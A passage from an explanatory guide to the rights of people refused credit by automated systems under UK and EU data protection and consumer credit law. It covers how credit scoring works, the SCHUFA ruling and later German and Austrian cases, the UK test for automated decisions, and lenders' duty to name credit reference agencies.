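# Explaining Automated Credit Refusals: What UK and EU Law Require

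## How an automated credit card refusal is made and which laws apply

In an automated credit refusal, software rather than an employee rejects the application. The software weighs the applicant's answers, the lender's own records and data from a credit reference agency, which collects records of people's borrowing and payments and supplies lenders with data or scores. Many UK lenders automate some or even most of their loan decisions, according to Fair4All Finance's *RM04 Credit Risk Lending Policy* (2024), a good-practice guide for small and medium-sized lenders. The guide suggests that a lender granting several hundred loans a month, with several years of customer data, could automate most of its decisions, possibly 90% or more.

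UK and EU law both give a refused applicant rights to an explanation, but not a right to the credit. *Credit reference agencies*, a guide from the UK charity Child Poverty Action Group (CPAG), opens with the words "There is no right to credit". An explanation can let the applicant spot a wrong entry or a misapplied rule and ask the bank to look again. A bank that has explained its refusal accurately may still stand by it.

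The rights come from several laws. The EU General Data Protection Regulation (EU GDPR) and the separate UK GDPR, which has applied in the UK since Brexit, govern the personal data used in the decision. Consumer credit law adds duties for lenders. In the UK, these come from the Consumer Credit Act 1974 and the rules of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates lenders and agencies. In the EU, they come from the Consumer Credit Directive of 2023. The EU AI Act gives a further right to an explanation.

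The UK and EU GDPRs place their duties mainly on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. A credit card application normally involves two controllers. The bank is the controller of the application, and the credit reference agency is the controller of its own file on the applicant. The three main UK agencies (Equifax, Experian and TransUnion) accept that role in a joint notice, the *Credit Reference Agency Information Notice (CRAIN)* (Equifax, 2024). An applicant who wants a full explanation may therefore have to ask both the bank and the agency.

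### From the form to the refusal

This section describes the steps a UK bank takes. EU banks follow much the same sequence, although in some member states, such as Belgium, lenders must consult a credit register kept by the central bank.

The applicant fills in an online form with details such as name, addresses, date of birth, job and income. If the applicant is already a customer, the bank adds its own records. Fair4All Finance describes the usual order of checks after that: identity and fraud first, then credit risk (how likely the person is to default), then affordability (whether repayments would push the person into difficulty). Lenders check credit risk before affordability to avoid questioning people at length about their spending and then refusing them anyway. No law requires this order, but it means a bank may refuse someone before comparing their income with their outgoings. Arguing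 that they can easily afford the card would then not address the reason for refusal.

To assess credit risk, the bank searches the agency's file on the applicant. The file lists the applicant's credit accounts, with the lender's name, the opening date, the balance, the limit and any missed payments. It also holds court judgments, insolvencies, electoral register entries and a record of earlier searches. A joint account or joint application creates a link in the file to the other person, which the agencies call a financial association. The bank may then check that person's history too, so a partner's bankruptcy can count against the applicant. Marriage or a shared address alone does not create the link.

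The search itself also leaves a record. Lloyds Bank's *If your credit card application is declined* distinguishes a "soft" search, which the bank runs when someone only checks their eligibility and which does not harm their score, from the "hard" search that follows a full application. Lloyds adds that a refusal after a full application goes on record with the agency and affects the score. This conflicts with TransUnion's *Major Credit Reference Agencies Launch Guide to Credit Information*, which calls it a myth that refusal damages a score, because lenders do not tell agencies whether they accepted or refused an application and the report shows only that the person applied. Lloyds probably means the hard search, which stays on the file whatever the outcome.

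The choice of agency can also matter. Not every lender supplies data to all three, and Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA final report on credit information market study* (2023) reported that the FCA's study found significant differences between the agencies' data. The study's remedies have yet to be implemented. FCA's *MS19/1* (2019), the regulator's page on the study, records a February 2026 consultation on how to implement them.

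The next step is the credit score, a number that estimates how likely a person is to repay. Calculating it is profiling, the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. The UK GDPR's definition of profiling expressly covers a person's "economic situation" and "reliability", as quoted in *What is ADM?* (2026), a draft document on automated decision-making (ADM) from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). The ICO is the UK's supervisory authority, the public body that enforces data protection law. Profiling alone does not make a decision solely automated. The decision must also have a significant effect on the person and be made without meaningful human involvement.

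A decision may involve two credit scores. The agency can calculate one from its own file and sell it to the bank. The bank can calculate another with its own scorecard, a table that gives points for each fact about an applicant and adds them up. Marks & Spencer's *Understanding credit scoring, credit reference and fraud prevention agencies*, a leaflet for M&S Bank customers, describes this method and says the bank sometimes uses agency scores too. According to Fair4All Finance, all high street lenders maintain their own scoring models, because a model fitted to a lender's own customers predicts better once it has about 1,500 to 2,000 past defaults to learn from. Such a model can also include facts the agency's score leaves out, such as the type of job on the application form. The ICO notes that a credit score may also come from machine learning techniques such as decision trees, and the reasons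 for a result are then harder to identify.

The bank compares the score with its cut-off, the score below which it refuses. The cut-off is a commercial choice, and a worked example from Fair4All Finance shows how much hangs on it. The example's lender loses money on any group of borrowers of whom more than 7.5% default within a year. It has also decided that no more than 5% of all its borrowers, taken together, should default. Past loans give these figures for the bands near the line:

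| Credit score | Share of this band that defaulted within 12 months | Share of everyone in this band or higher that defaulted |
|---|---|---|
| 668 to 722 | 7.4% | 3.4% |
| 593 to 667 | 9.2% | 4.4% |
| 559 to 592 | 10.6% | 5.3% |

A lender that wants the most profit sets the cut-off at 668, while one that only needs to stay within its 5% limit can go down to 593. The first lender refuses an applicant who scores 640, but the same score, from the same data, passes the second lender's cut-off. About 91 of every 100 people in that applicant's band did not default. first direct's *Credit scoring*, a page for customers of an online bank in the HSBC group, likewise explains that a refusal means only that the bank will not take the risk, not that the applicant is a bad payer.

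Many lenders use two cut-offs. They refuse applications that score below the lower one, approve those above the upper one, subject to the remaining checks, and send those in between to a trained assessor. So the score can also determine whether a person sees the application.

A good score does not guarantee acceptance, because banks also apply policy rules, which are fixed conditions that applicants must meet whatever their score. Halifax's *If your credit card application is declined* lists several for its credit cards. Applicants must have no county court judgments or bankruptcy, must not be students or unemployed, and must not have been refused a Halifax card in the last 30 days. A judgment is recorded in the credit agency's file, student status normally comes from the application form, and an earlier refusal is recorded in Halifax's own files but not in agency reports.

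One applicant can easily fail two rules and the cut-off at the same time. Fair4All Finance advises lenders to use no more than about 30 credit risk rules, partly because overlapping rules make it hard to establish, and therefore explain, the main reason for a refusal.

The last step is the refusal notice, in which the bank tells the applicant that it will not grant credit. The notice can be very short. The bank first direct promises to give the principal reason unless the law forbids it, and its example is that the applicant did not pass the bank's credit score.

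### What the bank and the agency each know

By the end of the process, the bank has the application form, its own customer records, the data and any score that the agency sent, its scorecard, its cut-off and its policy rules. If it keeps proper records, it can establish which of these led to the refusal. But according to Fair4All Finance, agencies give lenders the score but not the model that produced it. A bank that refused someone because of a low agency score may therefore be unable to explain why the score was low. The bank also cannot tell from the data whether another lender reported a missed payment correctly.

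The agency, by contrast, holds the file and its own scoring model, and it knows which bank searched, when and for what purpose. Sometimes it also receives the income and employment status that the applicant declared. It does not normally know the bank's cut-off, its policy rules or what the bank's own records contain, and the bank does not tell it the result. CPAG tells advisers that agencies cannot say why a lender refused. The refusal may not be based on the agency's data at all. Ulster Bank warns current account applicants that the cause may be other details from their application.

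Two passages in the joint notice make the division between agency and lender less clear. Equifax and the other agencies say that they may help clients create application models, so an agency could know a good deal about a particular bank's scorecard. They also say that their profiling can include inferring whether a lender accepted or declined an application. They still insist that the lender alone decides. The lender does send the refusal notice, but who takes the decision in law is a separate question.

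### The score an applicant can see

The score on a credit agency's website is usually not the one the bank used, though many people who find a "good" score there after a refusal conclude that the bank made a mistake. CYPSP's *How to check your credit report*, a page from a Northern Irish children's services partnership, explains that agencies produce guide scores that only the consumer sees, while lenders use their own ratings. At the end of 2025 Experian raised the maximum on its consumer scale from 999 to 1,250. Some people's scores jumped or fell, but their chances of getting credit did not change, according to StepChange's *Credit score*, a debt charity's guide.

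Agencies sell lenders scores that are separate from the guide score, such as Experian's Delphi score, and both first direct and M&S Bank say they may use agency scores. StepChange's statement that lenders use a person's credit history and not their score is therefore true of the guide score but too broad for agency scores in general. An applicant who asks for their score needs to specify whether they mean the guide score, the score the agency sold to the bank, or the bank's own score.

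### When the applicant must receive information

The ICO's *What rights do people have?* (2026), another part of the same draft guidance, lists three points at which UK organisations must inform people about automated decisions: when they collect the data, when a person asks, and when they make such a decision. For a refused applicant, it helps to divide the last point into the refusal and any challenge that follows.

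| Moment | EU provisions | UK provisions |
|---|---|---|
| The bank or agency collects the data | EU GDPR, Articles 13 and 14 | UK GDPR, Articles 13 and 14 |
| The bank refuses credit | Consumer Credit Directive 2023, Articles 18 and 19 | Consumer Credit Act 1974, section 157; UK GDPR, Article 22C; FCA rules on communicating with customers |
| The applicant asks for an explanation or for their data | EU GDPR, Article 15; Consumer Credit Directive 2023, Article 18; AI Act, Article 86 | UK GDPR, Article 15; Consumer Credit Act 1974, section 157 (name of the agency) |
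| The applicant challenges the refusal | EU GDPR, Article 22; Consumer Credit Directive 2023, Article 18 | UK GDPR, Article 22C; FCA rules on complaints |

In both GDPRs, Article 13 covers data from the applicant and Article 14 covers data from elsewhere, such as an agency's file. Articles 22 and 22C apply only if the refusal is a solely automated decision. The consumer credit provisions do not depend on that test, so an applicant not covered by those articles may still have a right to some information.

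The laws took effect at different times, and the date of the refusal determines which version governs it.

- The EU GDPR has applied since 25 May 2018.
- The UK GDPR has applied as a separate law since the Brexit transition period ended on 31 December 2020.
- Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR replaced the old Article 22 on 5 February 2026 without retroactive effect, as Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, explains, so a UK refusal from the day before still falls under the old text.
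- Section 157 of the *Consumer Credit Act 1974* at first obliged a UK lender to name the agency only on written request, and the duty to name it in the refusal notice has applied in full since 1 February 2011.
- The FCA's consumer credit rules have applied since 1 April 2014, and its Consumer Duty, a broader set of rules on the treatment of retail customers, since 31 July 2023 for products then on sale.
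- EU member states have had to apply their national versions of the Consumer Credit Directive of 2023 since 20 November 2026.
- The EU AI Act has applied in general since 2 August 2026, but its requirements for high-risk systems, including those for credit assessment, will apply only from 2 December 2027, as National Law Review reports.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delayed parts of the AI Act, leaving it unclear when Article 86, the right to an explanation, takes effect. The amended timetable in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* defers only Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III. Article 86 is outside that chapter, which suggests that it already applies. However, it covers only decisions based on a high-risk system, and the deferred sections include the rules that classify systems as high-risk.

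## Deciding whether the refusal counts as a solely automated decision

An applicant can rely on Article 22 of the EU GDPR, or on Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR, only if the refusal was a solely automated decision. In that case, they can ask for the logic involved, meaning the procedure and principles the system used to turn their data into a refusal, and for human intervention, meaning a review by a person who can change the result. Otherwise, they have fewer rights under data protection law. The EU and UK tests look similar but can lead to different results for the same refusal.

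### The three conditions in the EU GDPR

Article 22(1) of the EU GDPR covers decisions "based solely on automated processing, including profiling" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The leading judgment on it is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), from the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). Lawyers usually call the case SCHUFA Holding, after the German credit reference agency whose score was in dispute. The Court held that the article applies only if three conditions are met: there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing, and its effect is legal or similarly significant.

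The regulation does not define "decision", and the Court interpreted the word broadly. It relied partly on recital 71, which gives "automatic refusal of an online credit application" as an example. Recitals are explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles. They create no duties of their own, but courts use them to interpret the articles, and this example is very close to an online credit card refusal.

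Whether a decision is "solely" automated depends on what people did before it took effect. In *Automatisiertes Scoringverfahren stellt keine automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall dar* (2025), an order from the higher regional court in Nuremberg (OLG Nürnberg), the judges explained that an employee who merely adopts the system's recommendation plays only a formal part. The employee must take responsibility for the substance of the decision and have the information and competence to do so. But the judges also accepted a fairly light check, in which staff only pick out implausible results. A bank could arguably meet this standard by having someone skim each day's refusals, which would do little for an applicant whose refusal looked plausible but was based on an incorrect entry.

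Refusing a credit card rarely has a legal effect, because the applicant had no right to the credit, so the refusal usually has to have a similarly significant effect instead. OLG Nürnberg would ask whether the contract concerns a part of life that matters to the person, and whether they could get the same service elsewhere, even on much worse terms. A bank could use that approach to argue that refusing one card is not significant enough when many others are available. Recital 71 weakens that argument, because its example, the automatic refusal of an online credit application, contains no condition about other lenders. The CJEU also found that a score which leads to the refusal of a loan affects the person significantly "at the very least".

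### When the EU GDPR permits an automated refusal

Article 22(1) is worded as a right, but the CJEU reads it as a prohibition in principle, which binds the bank whether or not the applicant invokes it. Article 22(2) then allows a solely automated decision on three grounds:

- The decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract between the person and a controller (point (a)).
- EU or member state law authorises the decision and lays down suitable safeguards (point (b)).
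- The person has given explicit consent (point (c)).

Article 22(4) adds a stricter rule for special category data, such as data about health, ethnic origin, religion or trade union membership. A bank may base an automated decision on such data only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest, and it must have safeguards in both cases.

An automated refusal can therefore be lawful, but the duties to inform the applicant still apply because it is an automated decision.

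The contract ground is the obvious one for a bank, but the meaning of "necessary" is disputed. On a strict reading, the automation itself must be necessary, so a bank that could have paid an underwriter to read the application would fail the test. On a looser reading, only the decision must be necessary, and the bank would pass because it has to decide whether to offer credit before it can open a credit account.

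The wording of Article 22(2) favours the bank, since grammatically "the decision" must be necessary, but Recital 71 favours the applicant by applying the necessity requirement to decision-making "based on such processing". On the strictest reading, the contract ground would hardly ever apply, because a person could in principle take almost any lending decision. A more workable test is whether the bank could handle its applications at a reasonable speed and cost without automation. The case for necessity is then fair for a bank that promises thousands of applicants an instant answer and poor for a lender with a few applications a day. The CJEU did not settle the point in SCHUFA Holding, where the German court had asked about authorisation by national law.

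In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. It would have favoured lenders by making clear that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a person could have taken it. EDRi (2026), a European network of digital rights groups, objected that this change would weaken one of the GDPR's strongest safeguards.

Member state governments then seem to have dropped the idea. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), dated 20 February, went to government delegations for discussion a week later. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reported in March that the Council's draft no longer appeared to include the changes to the structure of Article 22. The wider proposal was still under consideration that spring, and the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*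 records an advisory committee's opinion of 18 March 2026. Unless the EU adopts an amending regulation, the existing wording applies and the meaning of "necessary" remains uncertain.

### The SCHUFA ruling on agency scores

The decision discussed so far was the bank's. In SCHUFA Holding, the court considered whether the credit agency had also made a decision by producing the score.

A lender refused the claimant, known as OQ, a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the agency what data it held on her and told it to erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score and outlined in general terms how it calculates scores. It would not say which facts it had taken into account or how much weight each carried, because it regarded these as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions. OQ complained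 to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse in 2018. The commissioner rejected her complaint in 2020, and she went to the Administrative Court of Wiesbaden, which referred the question to the CJEU.

The CJEU found that the score itself could meet all three conditions. The word "decision" was broad enough to include the result of a creditworthiness calculation. Producing the score was profiling and hence automated. On the score's effect, the Wiesbaden court had found that when a consumer applies to a bank for a loan, an insufficient score leads to refusal "in almost all cases". The CJEU concluded that an agency makes an automated decision when it produces a score on which a third party "draws strongly" in deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person scored.

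The Court's main practical reason was to avoid a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the agency would not have to explain the score under Article 15(1)(h), the part of the right of access that covers automated decisions. The bank might have that duty but could not fulfil it, because banks generally do not know how the agency arrived at the score. The applicant could then ask both and learn nothing useful. Treating the score as a decision puts the duty on the agency, which has the information.

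It also applies the prohibition to that company. An agency whose score plays this role needs one of the grounds in Article 22(2), and it normally has no contract with the applicant to rely on. The bank remains responsible for its own refusal. A single credit card application can therefore involve two automated decisions by two controllers, each of which owes the applicant a separate explanation.

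Under the ruling, the agency has taken an automated decision even if a clerk at the bank gives the final answer by following the agency's score. But this depends on how strongly the bank relied on the score, which the Court left to national courts to decide.

### How national courts have applied "draws strongly"

German courts have disagreed about what an applicant must show. PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions*, a survey of the cases up to late 2025, describes several regional courts that made it fairly easy:

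- In Leipzig, the court held in May 2024 that an abstract risk of the score determining the outcome was enough.
- In Bamberg, the court inferred in March 2025 that the score was decisive, from its commercial use and from letters the claimant had received from banks. It prohibited SCHUFA from producing the claimant's score by exclusively automated means and awarded €1,000.
- In Bayreuth, the court presumed in April 2025 that a SCHUFA score determines lenders' decisions unless the agency proves otherwise, and awarded €3,000.

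SCHUFA said it would appeal against all three. The higher regional courts have been much stricter. They require proof that the score decided the particular application, and claimants have generally failed to supply it.

The Nuremberg case shows how hard this can be. The agency had told three banks that the claimant was a "very critical risk" and had put the likelihood of his meeting his obligations at 1.93% or 3.92%. But for the two refusals the court examined in detail, of an overdraft and a property loan, the agency maintained that it had sent no score. It had passed on other information, including his entry in the public register of debtors. OLG Nürnberg held that such raw data are not a score, and that a bank could well have refused because of them alone. It added that banks also look at income and assets, which the agency's score does not take into account.

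The claimant argued that the agency should have to explain how lenders used its scores. The judges disagreed, because the agency knew no more about the banks' procedures than he did, and said they intended to dismiss his appeal. OLG München's *Kein Unterlassungsanspruch gegen automatisiertes Scoring* (2025), an order issued the following month, likewise required a claimant to show that a decision rested mainly on the score.

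The higher courts have a good argument from the CJEU's wording, because the condition "draws strongly" would mean very little if a theoretical possibility satisfied it. Their position on proof is harder to defend, because it partly reopens the gap that the CJEU wanted to close. To obtain an explanation of the score, an applicant needs to know how the bank used it, and the agency can answer that it does not know. Only the bank can resolve this, so an applicant should get it to confirm in writing that the score was the reason for the refusal before turning to the agency. The claimant in Bayreuth had evidence of specific refusals, some of which mentioned the score.

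In November 2025 the Wiesbaden administrative court that had referred SCHUFA Holding also took up the question and ruled that SCHUFA had breached a consumer's right of access. According to PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*, SCHUFA had failed to explain a score of 85.96% that preceded a loan refusal.

Austria's supreme administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), took a narrower line in June 2026. A mail-order company had looked up a man's credit score in 2019 to see whether it could let him pay by instalments or on invoice. The lower court had ordered the credit agency to explain the score, reasoning that such scores are a decisive factor for the agency's clients. The supreme court overturned this order because nobody had established whether the company took any decision about the man or how it affected him. The ruling is less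 of an obstacle for a refused credit card applicant, who can point to the refusal, but they would still need a finding that the bank relied on the score.

### Germany's new scoring law

Germany has since passed a law to replace its old scoring provision, section 31 of the Federal Data Protection Act. That section regulated only the use of scores and not their production, so the Wiesbaden court doubted that it could authorise what SCHUFA does. The replacement, section 37a, was enacted in May 2026 and was due to take effect on 20 November 2026. It creates an exception under Article 22(2)(b) of the EU GDPR for producing and using scores, subject to conditions (Bundesgesetzblatt, the federal law gazette, 2026).

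A score under this exception may not use special category data, the person's age, sex or name, data from social networks, information about payments into and out of bank accounts, or addresses. The old law let agencies use addresses as long as the score was not based exclusively on them. The parliamentary committee that drafted the section explained in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Recht und Verbraucherschutz* (2026) that the word "exclusively" had encouraged circumvention and that using addresses risked discrimination.

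The section also requires companies that produce scores to disclose certain information about them on request. As worded, this duty does not depend on proof that a particular bank drew strongly on the score. If courts read it that way, German applicants will avoid much of the difficulty that defeated the claimant in Nuremberg. People can also contest a decision based on a score, and the committee estimated, very roughly, that 20,000 a year would do so.

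One remaining objection is that section 37a adds to the exceptions for contract and explicit consent, so a lender may still try to rely on those instead. Members of the AfD, an opposition party, argued in the committee that applicants would consent to the use of barred data in the hope of better terms. The other objection is that the section may conflict with EU law. CRIF, itself a credit agency, made this objection to parts of an earlier draft in *Änderungen des §37a BDSG für mehr Rechtssicherheit* (2024). The CJEU had warned that national exceptions cannot override the GDPR's general principles or decide in advance how to balance an agency's interests against a person's. The committee tried to respect this by stating that section 37a is not a legal basis for processing data, so an agency still has to find one in Article 6 of the EU GDPR.

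### The UK test since February 2026

The UK test also has three parts, according to the ICO's draft guidance *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), updated in March. There must be a decision, it must be a "significant decision", and there must be "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Both quoted phrases come from Article 22A of the UK GDPR. The ICO lists automatic refusal of an online credit application among the effects that count as similarly significant, so a bank would struggle to argue that refusing a card is too minor to qualify.

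The biggest departure from EU law is in what follows if the refusal meets the test. In the UK there is no longer a general prohibition. A bank using ordinary personal data does not have to show that automation was necessary for a contract, that a law authorised it or that the applicant consented. It needs an ordinary lawful basis and must provide safeguards. Article 22B keeps strict limits for decisions based entirely or partly on special category data. These require one of the following:

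- explicit consent;
- necessity for a contract, together with a substantial public interest condition;
- a legal requirement or authorisation, again with such a condition.

The one other restriction the ICO mentions is that an organisation cannot base automated decisions on "recognised legitimate interests", a list of pre-approved public interest purposes. For most UK card applicants, the test therefore determines which safeguards they get, but seldom whether the bank was allowed to automate the refusal.

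For a person's involvement to be meaningful, the ICO expects them to review every decision while they can still change it, have the authority to do so, understand the system's logic and limitations, and take the relevant data into account. Ad hoc spot checks are not enough, because some applicants will get no check. This is stricter than the approach in Nuremberg, where picking out implausible results was sufficient. The ICO also tells organisations to record how the person was involved, so applicants have a specific record to ask for.

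Human work at other stages does not stop a decision from being solely automated. People who design the system act too early to influence an individual result, and staff who type in the application data leave the decision to the software. The ICO gives the example of a bank whose system sets credit limits from customers' spending and repayment history. Those decisions are solely automated even though a human reviews them only if a customer challenges the result. Heavy reliance on profiling makes meaningful involvement harder to show, since a reviewer may not be able to explain or question a complex score.

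For credit refusals, the most difficult part of the draft is its definition of a "decision". In the ICO's view, a system takes a decision only if it assesses the person's data in some way, not if it just carries out a rule that someone fixed beforehand. In the ICO's example, a business decides in advance which types of payment card to accept, so the software that rejects other types does not take a decision. But a lettings platform does take a decision when it assesses would-be tenants on their rental history, landlord ratings and payment behaviour.

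A score is clearly like the lettings platform example. A policy rule, such as refusing anyone with a recent bankruptcy, falls between the two examples. As with the payment cards, a person fixed the rule in advance, but this rule concerns the applicant's own financial history, and the bank adopted it because it regards a bankruptcy as a sign of risk. There is also some tension within the guidance, because if the author of a rule has taken all the decisions that follow from it, it is not obvious why the designer of a scoring system has not. A scorecard with a cut-off is a longer set of rules that people approved in advance. The ICO would presumably answer that the scorecard weighs facts about a person against each other and the single rule does not. This distinction is workable, but a bank with thirty overlapping rules would be unwise to rely on it.

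It is unsettled whether a UK court would treat an agency's score as a decision. SCHUFA Holding does not bind UK courts, because the CJEU decided it after the Brexit transition period, but they may take it into account. The ICO's draft does not discuss agency scores, but its general definition of a decision is broad enough to cover them, since it includes a conclusion reached after analysis that may "impact or influence actions taken". The CJEU's reasoning also applies in the UK, where lenders often receive a score without the model behind it. The UK agencies, however, insist that the lender alone decides. When Parliament rewrote the provisions in 2025, it left "decision" undefined, so it neither adopted the CJEU's interpretation nor ruled it out. If a UK court followed the CJEU, the agency would have to provide safeguards and explain its score, but it would not face a general prohibition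 as it would in the EU.

### Five refusals compared

A bank that uses two cut-offs can produce refusals on both sides of the line. The table applies the tests to five common situations.

| How the refusal came about | EU GDPR | UK GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| Software refuses because the score is below the cut-off | Solely automated | Solely automated |
| Software refuses because of a policy rule | Probably solely automated, since Article 22(1) does not require profiling | Unsettled; a simple rule set by a person may not count as a decision under the ICO's draft |
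| A clerk always follows the score | Solely automated; if the score came from an agency, the agency has probably taken a decision too | Solely automated; the agency's position is unsettled |
| An underwriter weighs further evidence and then refuses | Not solely automated, if the underwriter was really free to approve | Not solely automated, if the underwriter also had the training and authority to approve |
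| An agency score is one input among many | The agency has probably not taken a decision; the bank has, if its software refused without a person | The same for the bank; the agency's position is unsettled, with a weaker case for calling the score a decision |

A credit agency can defend itself by showing that its score was one factor among several, but this does not help the bank. If the bank's software combines the score with income, employment and customer records and then refuses the application without human involvement, the bank's decision is as automated as one based on the score alone.

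Whether an underwriter is meaningfully involved depends on what happened in the particular case. An underwriter who reads payslips and bank statements and sometimes approves low-scoring applicants is meaningfully involved. One who formally has the same powers, but has two minutes per file and has never departed from the score, has in practice the same role as the clerk in the row above. The refusal notice does not show an applicant which kind of review took place, so it makes sense to ask the bank what the underwriter looked at and whether they could have approved the application.

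### What the bank still owes when the test is not met

An applicant whose refusal falls outside these provisions can still request their data under Article 15 of the UK or EU GDPR. The bank and the agency must still process those data fairly and keep them accurate. It is disputed whether they must explain the logic of a score that did not lead to a solely automated decision.

Article 15(1)(h) of the EU GDPR entitles a person to know whether there is automated decision-making of the kind covered by Article 22(1) and (4) and, "at least in those cases", to receive meaningful information about the logic involved. The quoted phrase could limit the duty to Article 22 cases, leaving controllers free to explain more. Or it could set a minimum, so that the duty may extend to other profiling where fairness calls for it. Recital 63 supports the wider reading, since it refers to the logic involved in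 "any automatic personal data processing".

Courts have mostly read Article 15(1)(h) narrowly, holding that the right to an explanation requires an automated decision within Article 22. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof describes this as settled in its own case law. In *Endurteil v. 04.04.2025* (2025), LG München II, a regional court in Munich, likewise found no duty to explain a scoring algorithm without such a decision. An applicant whose file an underwriter carefully reviewed should therefore not count on Article 15(1)(h) for an explanation of the score, although that provision does not prevent the bank from giving one.

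In the EU, consumer credit law is the better route for that applicant. For example, under the new section 30(6) of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act, introduced by legislation of May 2026, a consumer can ask the lender for a clear explanation whenever the credit check involved automated processing of personal data, even if a person took the final decision.

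## What a UK lender must tell a refused applicant

A UK bank that refuses a credit card application may have to give the applicant information under two laws. Section 157 of the Consumer Credit Act 1974 requires the bank to name the credit reference agency whose information led to the refusal, whether software or a person made the decision. Article 22C of the UK GDPR requires it to provide information about the decision, but only if the decision was solely automated. Neither provision expressly mentions reasons, but the ICO reads Article 22C as requiring an explanation of why the system refused this person. That explanation would be much more useful to most applicants than the name of an agency.

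### Naming the credit reference agency

Section 157(A1) of the *Consumer Credit Act 1974* applies when a lender decides not to proceed with a credit agreement "on the basis of information" from a credit reference agency. When the lender tells the applicant of its decision, it must say, without being asked, that it based the decision on agency information and give the agency's details, "including its name, address and telephone number". The word "including" makes this list a minimum, so the lender can add other details, such as the agency's web address.

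Any information from the agency can trigger the lender's duty to name it, not just a score. A UK applicant therefore avoids the problem faced by the claimant in Nuremberg, where the court held that an entry in the register of debtors was not a score. A UK bank that refuses someone because the agency's file shows a county court judgment must name the agency, even if nobody calculated a score. But if the bank searches the file and refuses someone only because they gave their occupation as "student", it does not have to name the agency in the refusal, because it has not relied on the agency's information.

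Many refusals are less clear-cut because a scorecard combines points for facts from the application form and the agency's file. Section 157(A1) does not require the agency's information to be the only or main basis for the decision, so on a natural reading a combined score triggers the duty. The subsection contains no test for cases where a bank might argue that the applicant's answers on the form would have led to refusal anyway. A cautious bank will include the agency, because wrongly leaving it out is a criminal offence and including it takes one line.

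A bank may also have used more than one agency. The subsection refers to "a credit reference agency", but HM Treasury's *Policy statement on reform of the Consumer Credit Act 1974* (2026) summarises the duty as covering "any" agency whose information the lender relied on. On that reading, a bank that relied on both Equifax and Experian must name both. The agencies' files differ, so an applicant who checks only one could miss the entry that caused the refusal.

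The section requires the lender to name the source of its information but not to give a reason for the refusal. A bank complies if it tells the applicant that it refused on the basis of information from Equifax and gives Equifax's contact details. It does not have to identify the entry that counted against the applicant, disclose the score or cut-off, or explain whether the application failed a policy rule. The applicant then has to get their credit file and guess the reason, and someone with one missed payment and many recent searches could easily guess wrong.

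The applicant can still use the agency's name to find the company that holds the file. That company must disclose the file and deal with disputed entries, partly under sections 158 and 159 of the same Act. A refusal that mentions no agency suggests that the cause lies in the application form or the bank's own records. But the bank may also have overlooked the duty or relied on an exception, so it is worth asking the bank.

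### Asking which agencies the lender consulted

Section 157(1) gives a separate right to ask for agencies' names. It applies in "any other case", meaning where section 157(A1) does not. The student in the example above could use it to find out which agency the bank had searched. The two routes differ in several ways:

| | Section 157(A1) | Section 157(1) |
|---|---|---|
| When it applies | The lender refuses on the basis of agency information | Any other case, including where the lender approves the application |
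| Which agencies | Those whose information the lender based its decision on | Any that the lender asked about the applicant's financial standing |
| What the applicant must do | Nothing | Ask in writing |
| Minimum details | Name, address and telephone number, and a statement that the decision rests on agency information | Name and address |
| When the lender must act | When it communicates the refusal | Within a period that regulations set |

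The lender must receive the request within 28 days after the end of the "antecedent negotiations", the Act's term for the dealings that precede a credit agreement. A refusal would normally end those dealings, so the 28 days would run from the refusal. The limit applies only to this route. A lender that had to name an agency in the refusal and failed to do so cannot use the limit as a defence if the applicant complains after two months.

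Section 157(1) also binds a "negotiator", such as a broker or dealer who arranges the credit, and an "owner", a business that hires out goods. Someone who applied through an intermediary can therefore ask both the intermediary and the lender which agencies each contacted.

The words "in any other case" in section 157(1) leave a small gap. If a bank searches two agencies' files but bases its refusal on only one, it must name that agency in the refusal. Read literally, section 157(1) then gives the applicant no right to learn about the other agency, because the right applies only in other cases. A bank would gain little by insisting on this reading, and an access request under Article 15 of the UK GDPR offers another way to find out where data came from.

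Under section 157(4), a lender does not have to name the credit reference agency in the refusal if the application was for a consumer hire agreement, such as a car lease, or an agreement secured on land. These exclusions do not normally cover credit cards. They affect only the duty in section 157(A1), so applicants refused an excluded agreement can still ask for the agency's name under section 157(1).

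### Exceptions and the criminal offence

Section 157(2A) releases a lender from disclosing information under either route if the disclosure would do any of the following:

- contravene the UK GDPR;
- breach an "assimilated obligation", a duty from EU law that the UK kept after Brexit;
- create, or be likely to create, a serious risk of violence or intimidation to anyone;
- prejudice, or be likely to prejudice, the prevention or detection of crime, the capture or prosecution of offenders, or the administration of justice.

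The crime exception is the most likely to matter for a credit card, because banks verify identity and check for fraud before they assess credit risk. A bank that suspects a stolen identity could argue that naming its source would help the fraudster. But the exception depends on the probable effect of the particular disclosure, so suspecting fraud is not enough if the applicant could learn nothing harmful from the name of one of three well-known agencies. The exception only removes a duty to disclose, so it does not allow the bank to invent another reason for the refusal.

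A lender that breaks either disclosure duty commits an offence under section 157(3). HM Treasury lists the Act's enforcers as the FCA, local Trading Standards services in Great Britain and a government department in Northern Ireland. The lender has a defence if it proves that the failure came from a cause such as a mistake, an accident or wrong information from someone else, and that it took all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence. A one-off error in a letter template might qualify, but a bank would struggle to prove due diligence if it had never checked whether its template included the agency's telephone number.

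The duty that gives an applicant the least information is the one Parliament backed with a criminal offence, probably because compliance is easy to check. Anyone can see whether a letter contains a telephone number, but people can reasonably disagree about whether an explanation is good enough.

### Information about an automated decision

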